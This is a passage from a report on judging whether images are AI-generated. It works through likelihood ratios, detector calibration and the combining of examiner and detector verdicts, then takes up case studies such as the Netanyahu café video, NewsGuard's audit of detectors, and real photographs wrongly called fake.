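A standard test of a system that produces likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* gives the formula for face comparison. For synthetic media it becomes:

**Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the real items]**

A system that always returns a ratio of 1 contributes log₂ 2, or 1, for every item, so its Cllr is 1. A perfect system would return very large ratios for fakes and ratios near zero for real items, and its Cllr would approach 0. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply, since a ratio of 100 contributes about 0.01 if the item is fake but 6.7 if it is real. A Cllr above 1 means that users would do better to ignore the system.

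The best version of the speech system had a Cllr of 0.638, about the same as a well-calibrated yes-or-no verdict that is right 84% of the time. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems and concluded that it is unclear what counts as a good Cllr.

*Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* shows how to split Cllr into two parts. One measures how poorly the system distinguishes the groups. The other measures the extra loss from stating likelihood ratios of the wrong size, which better calibration could remove.

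A reliability diagram shows the calibration problem. The horizontal axis gives the probability the detector assigned, the vertical axis gives the share of items that were fake, and each point represents a group of items with similar scores. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated. If images with scores around 0.9 are fake only 60% of the time, their point lies well below the diagonal and the detector is overconfident. A detector that gave every image the base rate would have its single point exactly on the diagonal, but its scores would not help the user distinguish fake images from real ones.

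Mistakes in grouping can also distort the calibration error. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* describes a bug in its earlier analysis. Many images had identical scores, and the software grouped them by their order in the data file, which listed real and fake images separately. This produced a calibration error of 0.268 instead of the correct 0.008.

### Calibration on unfamiliar generators

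The largest practical problem is that a calibration fitted to one generator may fail on another. For the same study, Md Anas Biswas of the University of Portsmouth fitted a calibration on six face-swapping methods that a detector handled well, then applied it unchanged to images from 21 generators.

The results depended on how well the detector ranked images from each generator. The study measures this with AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image, so 0.5 is guessing. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points where AUC was above 0.85, and by 45 points where it was below 0.60. Three calibration methods failed in almost the same way, so a better formula would not have solved the problem.

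About 100 labelled frames from a new generator were usually enough to reduce the detector's calibration error to 3 to 5 points, even when the detector did no better than chance on that generator. But a detector can be well calibrated without being able to tell real images from fake ones. About 83% of the images in the study were fake, so a recalibrated detector that could not tell them apart would give every image a score near 83%. The odds of an image being fake would be the same before and after using the detector, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. An expert who presented that 83% as evidence of AI generation would be reporting the proportion of fakes in the test set.

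The speech results show the same weakness. Only one of the four calibration sets that Negroni and colleagues tried gave a Cllr below 1, and it contained fakes from three of the ten generators in the main test. They then applied that calibration to two other collections of recordings. Summing their published averages gives fakes a total log ratio of 0.94 in the original collection, 0.00 in the second and −0.43 in the third. The typical fake in the third collection therefore counted as slight evidence of real speech. Real recordings there averaged even lower, at −1.20, so the detectors could still partly separate the groups, but the ratios were misleading.

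Even with good calibration data, a detector can rely on a shortcut, such as a quirk of the dataset. The team deliberately added a sixth detector that measured only silence length, because synthetic clips in the original collection tend to have shorter pauses. The system's error rate fell from about 20% to 12%, and for one generator the new detector's average log ratio corresponded to a likelihood ratio of about 10. A court could mistake that figure for evidence about the voice, when it reflects how someone assembled the dataset.

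A platform facing hundreds of fakes from one known app could collect 100 examples and recalibrate the detector. The picture editor cannot do this without knowing which generator, if any, made the underpass photograph. The study also found that unusually inconclusive scores across a batch can reveal an unfamiliar generator without labels, but the editor has only one photograph. The editor can at least measure how often the detector wrongly flags genuine photographs sent through the same messaging app.

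### How large a ratio the tests can support

Small tests can produce misleadingly large likelihood ratios. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested Hive's detector on 200 AI-generated images and 200 real ones. It caught 84% of the generated images and flagged none of the real ones. Dividing 84% by a false positive rate of zero gives an infinite ratio, which no finite test can justify. As Ali notes, a detector with an actual false positive rate as high as 1.83% could plausibly flag none of 200 real images. Using that rate gives a ratio of about 46.

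To support a ratio of 1,000 by the same method, a detector would have to catch every fake and make no mistakes on about 3,700 real images. The Dublin study's classifier test had 60 real images, and the examiner wrongly called four of them (7%) fake. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. On the published figures, the examiner's verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 13, but sampling error in the false positive rate alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 50.

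The kind of test material matters as much as the amount. *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex*, a paper on skeletal remains, sets out requirements that apply equally well to images. The test items must represent the relevant population, reflect the conditions of the case and be separate from the training data. For the underpass photograph, the test items should be recent phone pictures of emergencies, sent through a messaging app, because research portraits lack the faults found in such pictures.

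### Combining the examiner and the detector

The Dublin figures can be used to work through a disagreement. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains how to derive a likelihood ratio from an examiner's decisions, including "inconclusive". For images, the ratio is the share of fakes that receive a given verdict divided by the share of real images that receive it. Unlike the proportion of correct verdicts, this ratio does not depend on how many fakes the test contains.

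| | Verdict "fake" | Verdict "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 0.94 / 0.07 = 13.4 | 0.06 / 0.93 = 0.065 |
| FaceOnLive | 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75 | 0.30 / 0.92 = 0.33 |

If the errors are independent, multiplying the ratios gives the strength of each combination. The last three columns show the resulting chance that an image is fake at three base rates.

| Examiner | FaceOnLive | Combined ratio | 1% | 25% | 60% |
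|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | Fake | 118 | 54% | 98% | 99% |
| Fake | Real | 4.4 | 4% | 59% | 87% |
| Real | Fake | 0.56 | 0.6% | 16% | 46% |
| Real | Real | 0.02 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 3% |

In the second row, a base rate of 25% means prior odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 4.4 gives odds of 4.4 to 3, or a 59% chance that the image is fake. With the same pair of verdicts, the image is very probably real if the base rate is 1%, and probably fake if it is 60%, the share of fakes in the Dublin test. At a base rate of 1%, even two "fake" verdicts mean only slightly more than a 50% chance that the image is fake.

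The underpass photograph fits the third row. If its examiner and detector performed like those in Dublin, the two results would almost cancel out, leaving slight support for the photograph being real. The earlier calculation gave a likelihood ratio of 3.6 in favour of AI generation, mainly because it treated the 97% score as a ratio of 32. The Dublin data support a ratio of only 8.75 for a "fake" verdict from FaceOnLive, whatever percentage the detector reports with it.

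### Do they make the same mistakes?

The Dublin data allow a partial check of whether the examiner's errors are independent of the detectors'. If they are, the examiner and FaceOnLive should agree on about 75% of the images. They agreed on 77%, a difference of only two or three images. The expected agreement is 64% with DecopyAI and 66% with Bitmind, and Rettinger and colleagues observed the same figures.

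They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what they would reach by giving the same number of each verdict at random. Kappa was 0.54 for the examiner and FaceOnLive. Two accurate judges often agree because both are right, and kappa would have been about 0.51 here if their errors were independent, so 0.54 does not show that they shared errors.

Overall agreement, however, is a poor test of the figure of 118, which depends on how often the examiner and FaceOnLive both call a real image fake. With independent errors, this should happen about once in every 180 real images, and the test had 60. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on 115 images and were both wrong on three of them. Counting directly, the ratio for two verdicts of "fake" is about 40 if one of those three images was real and about 20 if two were. If none were, the test sets no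 upper limit on the ratio. The Dublin results are compatible with independence but cannot establish a ratio as high as 118.

A larger test shows that the problem is real, at least between detectors. Ali ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 real photographs. One wrongly flagged 336 and another 110. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have flagged about 18 photographs, but both flagged at least 32. Multiplying the two detectors' ratios gives a ratio of about 73 for a double flag, while counting the double flags directly gives about 42.

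Compression is an obvious shared cause of false positives. It can smear skin and lettering so that an examiner mistakes them for AI generation, and it can disturb the pixel patterns that a detector uses. Suppose that one real image in ten is heavily compressed. The examiner wrongly rejects 40% of those and the detector 50%, while each rejects one in 30 of the rest. Their overall false positive rates are still 7% and 8%, as in Dublin, but both now reject about 2.1% of real images, instead of the 0.56% expected if their errors were independent. If they catch fakes at the same rates as before, the likelihood ratio for two "fake" verdicts falls from 118 to about 31. At a base rate of 1%, the chance that the image is fake falls from 54% to 24%.

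If the editor knows that the image is heavily compressed, the calculation should use the error rates for compressed images. In this example, the examiner and the detector would each call 20% of real compressed images fake, so two verdicts of "fake" would have a ratio of only about 3. Testing both on images with the same history as the disputed one is therefore better than applying a general discount for dependence. If no such test exists, the expert can report a range, such as 31 to 118, and explain which assumption produces each end.

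### Putting the ratio into words

ENFSI (2024), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, offers an example of a verbal scale in a guideline that dates from 2015:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None for either |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
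| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong |

On this scale, the Dublin ratio of 4.4 is weak support for "fake", and 118 only just counts as moderately strong. For ratios below 1, the expert inverts the number and reports support for the alternative. The ratio of 0.56 inverts to about 1.8, which is too small for any label on the scale.

A label without its number can mislead even a careful reader, because labels are easy to misplace and different scales use the same words differently. In a footnote, Negroni and colleagues cite the European guideline but call ratios between 1,000 and 10,000 "moderately strong", one step too low. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that the UK Forensic Science Regulator uses "much more probable" for ratios between 100 and 1,000. The European guideline uses that phrase for the next band up.

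ENFSI requires the expert to choose the label from the ratio and never the reverse. The expert must also compare at least two explanations, since a finding that fits one may fit the other equally well. In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) criticise the statement that glass fragments on a man's clothes "are consistent with coming from the broken window" because it omits how likely the fragments would be if he had not broken the window. "Consistent with AI generation" similarly omits how likely the finding would be if the content were not AI-generated.

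An expert who got the second row of the Dublin results could write:

> An examiner who had not seen the software's result judged the picture fake. FaceOnLive, run on 3 December 2026, classified it as real. Together, these results are about 4 times more probable if an AI system generated or materially altered the picture than if it is an unaltered photograph. This is weak support for the first explanation over the second. The figure comes from a test of one examiner on 90 fake and 60 real images, and it assumes that the examiner's errors were independent of the software's. It is not the probability that the picture is fake, which also depends on the other evidence. I will review this conclusion if that evidence changes which explanations I should compare.

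The number comes before the label, as *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends. The date matters because companies update their detectors, and Rettinger and colleagues advise investigators to treat each result as valid for the time of the test. The last sentence adapts a caveat from the lawyers' primer.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the statement, the expert warns against the prosecutor's fallacy. In its usual form, someone confuses the probability of the evidence if a claim is false with the probability that the claim is false given the evidence. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes a version for likelihood ratios. A lawyer hears that the evidence is 118 times more probable if a picture is fake than if it is real, and tells the jury that the odds are 118 to 1 that it is fake. Those odds equal a probability above 99%, but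 the probability in the table is 54% at a base rate of 1%. The lawyer has implicitly assumed that the picture was equally likely to be real or fake before anyone examined it.

Cuellar's example comes from a modified murder case. Police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's garden that was consistent with the victim's jacket. About 5 million similar tabs were in circulation, and Cuellar guessed there were 500 million dissimilar ones. A matching tab was then about 101 times more probable if it came from the jacket than if it came from some other item. But treating every tab in the state as an equally likely source gave prior odds of 1 in 505 million, so the final odds were about 1 in 5 million. That prior is debatable because it ignores any reason to connect the defendant with the victim, but the example shows that a likelihood ratio can be very different from the odds a lawyer wants,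 which here are the odds that the tab came from the jacket.

### Objections to likelihood ratios

The zipper case also shows how much the ratio can depend on reference data. If Cuellar had guessed 5 billion dissimilar tabs, the ratio would have risen to about 1,001 and its label would have changed from "moderately strong" to "strong". The prior odds would have fallen by nearly the same factor, leaving the final odds unchanged. A court that heard only the ratio would have thought the evidence stronger without good reason. The choice of real photographs similarly affects the ratio for images. A detector tested on clean portraits will have fewer false positives, and hence a higher ratio, than the same detector tested on compressed phone pictures.

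Some statisticians object to giving the court a likelihood ratio. Cuellar describes Lund and Iyer's argument that Bayesian reasoning does not justify replacing one's own likelihood ratio with someone else's. On this view, the expert should give jurors the information they need to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. For a disputed photograph, that would mean presenting the error counts, the kinds of images tested and the reasons for suspecting shared errors. A good report should include this information anyway, but few jurors could combine it without help.

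Readers may also misunderstand the number. *Current state*, a review of how forensic scientists interpret DNA transfer, describes an experiment in which lay people assessed evidence similarly whether the report used a likelihood ratio, a verbal label or another format. Earlier experiments had found differences, but they used excerpts instead of whole reports. Research on doctors and nurses is also mixed. In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, two studies found that likelihood ratios led to fewer correct estimates than sensitivity and specificity did, one found that both led to equally poor estimates, and two found that likelihood ratios helped.

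ENFSI warns that readers may misread even the verbal labels, taking "weak support" for one explanation as support for the other. The DNA paper suggests adding a short table of prior and posterior odds, like the one for the Dublin results. This seems the best remedy because readers can see the effect of the evidence without multiplying.

Quantifying an examiner's judgment is harder. An examiner who sees that a firefighter's strap connects to nothing has no database of such straps to consult. ENFSI allows experts to base probabilities on experience, but they must give a number and document its basis. It also advises them to consider testing how much the ratio changes with other plausible numbers. An expert who cannot arrive at a ratio should not assess the strength of the evidence. A blind test like Dublin's is a firmer basis than experience, although it gives every verdict of "fake" the same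 ratio, whether the examiner saw six fingers or a slightly odd shadow. Separate ratios for each level of confidence would fix this but would require many more images.

When researchers have measured examiners in other fields, the ratios have often been lower than the examiners' language implied. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found ratios that were only modest compared with published verbal scales. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* reached a similar conclusion about firearms examiners. Phrases such as "strong indications of AI" may therefore be stronger than a test would support, and the difficulty of measuring an examiner is a poor reason to accept them.

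### Requiring corroboration instead

Ali proposes a simpler approach called abductive corroboration. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation from several clues. The investigator accepts that an image is AI-generated only if at least two different methods flag it, and does not calculate a combined ratio. Ali compares this to the rule in Scottish criminal law that crucial facts need evidence from a second independent source.

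Ali tested the idea on 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, collected from X in April 2026, and on 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The three open-source detectors predated the generator.

| Detectors that must flag an image | AI images caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

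Requiring two flags removed more than 90% of the false positives but also lost about a quarter of the correct detections. Requiring three removed the remaining false positives but missed almost every AI image. Most of those misses were due to one detector, which caught only 7.5% of the AI images at its normal threshold. Its scores did separate the two groups at a much lower threshold, so calibration might have made it useful.

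On a subset of 400 images, Ali added Hive's detector and a check for OpenAI's watermark. Ali then counted an image as AI-generated if at least two of the five methods flagged it. This rule caught 91.5% of AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of real ones. Its overall accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92% for Hive alone, but Hive made no false positives on the same images. Ali did not test whether one detector with a stricter threshold could match the rule. The old Flickr photographs may also have differed from the 2026 images in ways unrelated to AI.

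The rule is easier to explain than a likelihood ratio and doesn't require anyone to estimate a base rate, but someone still has to measure how well it works. In the larger test, two or more flags had a likelihood ratio of about 42, which is moderate support on the European scale. The rule also gives no weight to a method that labels an image real, and it treats two weak detectors the same as two strong ones. If both detectors were trained on similar data, their agreement may add little evidence beyond a single result.

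An examiner could serve as one of the two methods, although Ali tested only software. The underpass photograph would then fail the rule, because only the detector flagged it. The editor could not report that AI had generated the picture. The editor also could not report that it was real, because a rule requiring two flags missed 30% of the AI images in Ali's larger test.

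## The Netanyahu café video and other real images called fake

In March 2026, social media users cited a 96.9% score from Hive's detector as proof that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Hive had given that score, which was almost identical to the underpass photograph's, to a real video of Netanyahu buying coffee. Journalists established that the video was real mainly with provenance evidence, and they documented it well enough to estimate how much each piece should have changed the beliefs of someone who had seen only the score.

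### The rumour and the video

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Netanyahu visited several sites over the next two weeks, but journalists had little or no access and his office distributed the footage, according to the Reuters report *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026). *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces the rumour to claims on 9 March that a missile had killed his brother. The rumour grew when Netanyahu missed a cabinet meeting two days later. Between 9 and 17 March, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms.

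Claims that AI was involved began after he gave a press conference by video link on 12 March. In a low-resolution still, one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2026) explains that the extra "finger" was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand had six fingers and that this was a classic sign of AI. A sixth finger would have been strong evidence that the video was AI-generated, but Tuquero found that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the speech.

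On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Sceptics objected that the coffee should have spilled, that his pocket seemed to jump, and that the café's till showed a 2024 date. Some posted the Hive result, which appears in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a report from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Other detectors gave the opposite result, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), an article for the news agency AFP.

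### What confirmed it

Reuters checked the location by matching the interior to file pictures of the café, then established the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. PolitiFact also matched the beams and a pair of shelves to a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. The BBC, quoted at length in *Why Netanyahu released a 'proof of life' video* (Winston, 2026), pointed out that the café's pictures included several angles and behind-the-scenes shots.

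The shelves alone are fairly weak evidence. They tie the video to a particular room, but a forger could have given a generator photographs of that room. The café's pictures are much stronger evidence because they show the same visit from other angles, and someone outside Netanyahu's office published them.

Forensic analysis mostly supported the video's authenticity too. GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid, examined the picture and sound and found no sign of AI. WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, who judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the teams attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, although they found that the date on the till was in 2026.

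Nobody has established why Hive's detector gave such a high score. NewsGuard infers that the detector was reacting to a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions. The WITNESS teams thought the blur and smooth skin probably came from portrait mode, a phone setting that softens everything behind the subject. Either would be light retouching, which does not make a video AI-generated. To test these explanations, someone would need to run the detector on the original recording with and without the blur.

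### Starting from 96.9%

Suppose a reader takes the score at face value, as a 96.9% chance that AI generated the video, or odds of about 31 to 1. The reader then learns about the café's pictures and has to estimate how probable they would be if the video were AI-generated and how probable they would be if it were real.

If the visit took place, the café might well post pictures of it, so a probability of 1 in 2 is reasonable. If the video was generated, someone would have had to fake matching pictures from several angles and get the café to publish them the same day. Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the pictures are 500 times more probable if the video is real, which cuts the odds that it was generated to 31 to 500, or about a 6% chance.

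The forensic findings lower the estimate less. If specialists find nothing suspicious in 90% of real videos and 30% of good fakes, a clean result is three times as likely for a real video. That reduces the chance that this video is fake to about 2%. Treating the four specialists' findings as one piece of evidence is safer because their tools may share weaknesses.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the most important one is how hard it would have been to fake the café's pictures:

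| Chance of such pictures if the video was generated | Chance of generation after the café's pictures | After the forensic findings too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The first row is roughly the position of someone who believes the Israeli government could easily fake the pictures and have the café post them. Such a person can look at all this evidence and still think the video is probably fake. More detector results would do little to change their mind, because the disagreement is about what the government and the café could and would do.

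The starting odds of 31 to 1 were also too high because they ignored the base rate of AI generation among such videos. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime misinformation, told BOOM that proving an official government account posted an AI video requires much stronger evidence than proving a random TikTok clip is AI-generated. If 1% of comparable official videos were AI-generated, the score would imply only a 24% chance that this one was. The café's pictures, at 1 in 1,000, would reduce that chance to about 0.06%.

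Evidence that Netanyahu was alive kept accumulating. On 17 March he posted a video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said the president had sent him to check that Netanyahu was all right. By November, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove Czech PM Babiš Refused to Shake Hands* (2026) was addressing a dispute over a handshake in a clip of Netanyahu with the Czech prime minister. Covering up Netanyahu's death would by then have required help from the US and Czech governments.

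### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard then tested whether detectors often make this kind of mistake. In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues collected 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They divided the pictures equally among ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and used them to make two edited versions of each picture. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. For the heavy edit, they asked for a change in meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship or different flags.

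They then ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". The table shows the share of each group that the detectors flagged. The second column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result for real pictures.

| Detector | Real pictures flagged | Compatible true rate | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
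|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20–64% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1–30% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 0–20% | 27% | – |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 0–20% | 27% | 33% |

The Hive figure for heavy edits is missing because NewsGuard published a count and a percentage that do not match.

Together, the five detectors wrongly flagged real pictures in 10 of 75 attempts, a false positive rate of 13.3%. No single detector had that rate, and a different five detectors could have produced a very different average. The ranges are wide because each detector saw only 15 pictures. A detector that wrongly flags one real picture in six would still make no errors on 15 pictures about 6% of the time, so the clean results for Hive and Sightengine don't prove that either is reliable.

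The audit does give some evidence that ScamAI is more prone to false positives than Hive. The two disagreed on six real pictures, and ScamAI was wrong every time. If they were equally prone to error, all six disagreements would go against the same detector only about 3% of the time. For ZeroGPT and Hive, which disagreed on three pictures, that chance is 25%, so the audit doesn't show which of them is more prone to false positives.

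Sightengine and Hive cleared every real picture but were worse at catching heavy edits. Sightengine missed 10 of 15. NewsGuard gives two different figures for Hive, but by either one it caught fewer than AI or Not, ScamAI or ZeroGPT. AI or Not had one false positive and missed no heavy edits, seemingly avoiding the usual trade-off between the two kinds of error, but it also flagged 87% of the light edits.

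Whether flagging a light edit is a mistake depends on the definition of synthetic. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that the company's model will classify a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model is meant to flag images that AI has generated or heavily edited. This report does not count light retouching as synthetic, so the 15 lightly edited pictures belong with the real ones. Counting them that way raises the overall false positive rate from 13% to 38%.

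The same difference explains much of the detectors' disagreement. They disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Six to ten of those were real pictures, so the detectors disagreed on at least 25 of the 30 edited images. A journalist who checks an edited photograph with several tools can expect a split result even if every tool is working as its developers intended.

The light edits also matter for the café video because NewsGuard had asked for a blurred background. Hive's detector flagged none of the untouched pictures but about a quarter of those with the blur, which makes NewsGuard's explanation of the 96.9% more plausible. In Ali's test, Hive caught 84% of AI-generated images. Combining the two results gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 for distinguishing a generated image from a lightly retouched one, far below 31. Because there were few light edits, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2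 to 8. Both tests also used still images, so the ratio is only a rough guide for a video.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times ran a larger test in February 2026. Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes more than 1,000 scans by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools did better overall on real images than on fake ones, and the few that could analyse video did well on genuine recordings. Many identified a simple picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, though ChatGPT failed to do so moments after creating it. More had trouble with a generated view of a seaside port. Most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered arrest picture that the White House had posted.

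This is compatible with NewsGuard's more worrying headline that leading tools often label authentic content as fake. The four detectors with usable figures in NewsGuard's audit were right on 83% of the real pictures and 77% of the heavy edits, so they too did slightly better on the real ones. But most news photographs are real, so even a modest false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

### Why real news photographs get high scores

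The companies that responded to NewsGuard mostly blamed image quality. Ng said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, cited resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. A photograph of a night-time missile strike forwarded through two messaging apps could have all of them.

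The point about compression has the strongest independent support. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system of five detectors that misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, calling 66 real images fake and missing 40 fakes. The misclassified images had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the others, which means they were more heavily compressed. Three of the five detectors rely on fine pixel patterns that compression removes. Contrast and sharpness made no measurable difference, which counts against part of Baroud's explanation. However, the comparison includes the missed fakes, so it does not isolate the causes of false positives.

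Phones can also add traces to images. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, based on tests in February 2024, notes that the iPhone's portrait and night modes use AI to improve pictures. In a small experiment, *Deepfakes* (2025) compared photographs of the same scenes taken with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light. In one example, a detector's accuracy was 50% lower for the dark version, which the phone had automatically merged and enhanced.

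*LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test on a million smartphone photos, attributes false alarms to image processing and the detectors' training data rather than to the brightness of the scene. Darkness could still matter if it triggers heavier processing. Most of the photos predate the latest AI cameras, so the test can't show whether newer phones make the problem worse. At a threshold of 0.5, some detectors flagged none of the real photos, while one flagged 98.1%. Flagging none doesn't prove that a detector works, because one that calls every image real would get the same result.

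Professional editing may also cause real images to be called fake. After an air strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari published pictures of the victims that X users dismissed as AI. Kouchari responded by posting the originals next to the published versions, according to anlen and Alimardani (2026) in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. The people were in identical positions, but the published pictures were far more heavily processed. The two WITNESS researchers caution that such edits may include AI-based filters, which can confuse automated checks.

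People who look for visual clues also mistake real images for AI-generated ones. Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated, citing the garbled English on his blanket. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) explain in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. Garbled lettering is a good clue only if it would be unusual in the real scene.

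### The liar's dividend

A false positive is especially useful to someone who wants people to disbelieve a real picture. The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gains by calling real evidence fake, a tactic that works better as the public learns how convincing AI fakes can be. Alimardani and Rigot date the term to 2018, when researchers predicted that deepfakes would help people deny real events as well as invent false ones. The tactic can work without a detector, because talk of AI fakes leads listeners to assume that a larger share of content is fake. That assumption also makes any detector's flag look more convincing.

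In October 2023, at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, the Israeli government posted a photograph that it said showed the burnt body of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* reports that the influencer Jackson Hinkle called the picture AI-generated and posted a screenshot from the detector AI or Not as proof. The technology news site 404 Media tested the picture with the same tool and got the same result, but four other detectors gave a different one.

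Farid told 404 Media that the picture showed no sign of AI. He pointed to the straight edges of a table leg and to shadows that all fitted an overhead light, details that generators of the time usually got wrong. His own classifiers also labelled it real. But he could not tell what the picture showed or when it was taken, and suggested asking a coroner, so his analysis did not confirm the Israeli government's account of the photograph. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, recorded that some Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checks on X, supported the AI claim while others rejected it.

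By 2026, people on several sides of the Iran war were calling real images fake. After a strike on a school in Minab killed around 170 people, according to Iranian authorities, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot observe that the Iranian state, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, now faced the same accusation. Alberto Fittarelli, discussing the café video in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said the prime minister's need to prove he was alive "shows that the risk cuts both ways".

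Some people sincerely doubt real videos. In May 2025, some viewers said that footage of Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Gaza was AI-generated, but Farid again found no sign of it. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage genuine, but they regard its message, that Palestinians welcomed the operation, as propaganda. Viewers had reason to distrust that message, but they were wrong to say the video was AI-generated.

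A published score helps a false accusation because it looks like a neutral measurement, and some accusers now invent one. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly marked signs of AI in Kouchari's photographs. Two specialists consulted by anlen and Alimardani doubted that any real detector had produced them, and a second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. In another case, an account applied error level analysis to an Instagram screenshot of a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The screenshot still showed the app's buttons, and its compression made the analysis worthless. The thread still got more than 600,000 views, though that doesn't show how many people believed it.

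An accuser can also easily get a genuine score by trying several detectors and publishing only the one that helps. Someone who ran NewsGuard's 15 real pictures through all five detectors would have found at least one verdict of "AI-generated" for between six and ten of them, depending on how far the errors overlapped. They would have found one for every heavily edited picture, since AI or Not flagged all 15. At least one detector is therefore only 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to flag a picture that AI has heavily altered as a real one, which is weak support at best on the European scale. A reader who sees a single screenshot, as many people did with the café video, can't tell how many other detectors the accuser tried.

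## The White House arrest photograph and Google's contradictory answers

A single result can also mislead the journalist who obtained it. On 22 January 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, reported that the White House had altered an arrest photograph with Google's AI tools. Its evidence was a watermark check, which is normally more reliable than a classifier's score. Later that day, two more checks of the same picture gave two different answers.

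### Two versions of one arrest

That Thursday, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and activist, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota, where a local immigration enforcement official is a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looks composed as an agent leads her away. About half an hour later, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the White House posted the same scene on X with Levy Armstrong in tears and text calling her a "far-left agitator".

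NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* (2026) describes the second picture as highly realistic and notes that the change is visible only when the picture is placed next to the earlier version. Most of the detectors in the New York Times test also missed the edit.

When two versions of a photograph differ, someone has altered at least one of them, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Image search tools found that Noem's version appeared online first. Jordan Kushner, a lawyer for Levy Armstrong, was at the arrest and told The Intercept that Levy Armstrong "definitely wasn't crying". Kushner has an interest in the case, but Noem, whose government was prosecuting Levy Armstrong, had no obvious reason to make her look calmer.

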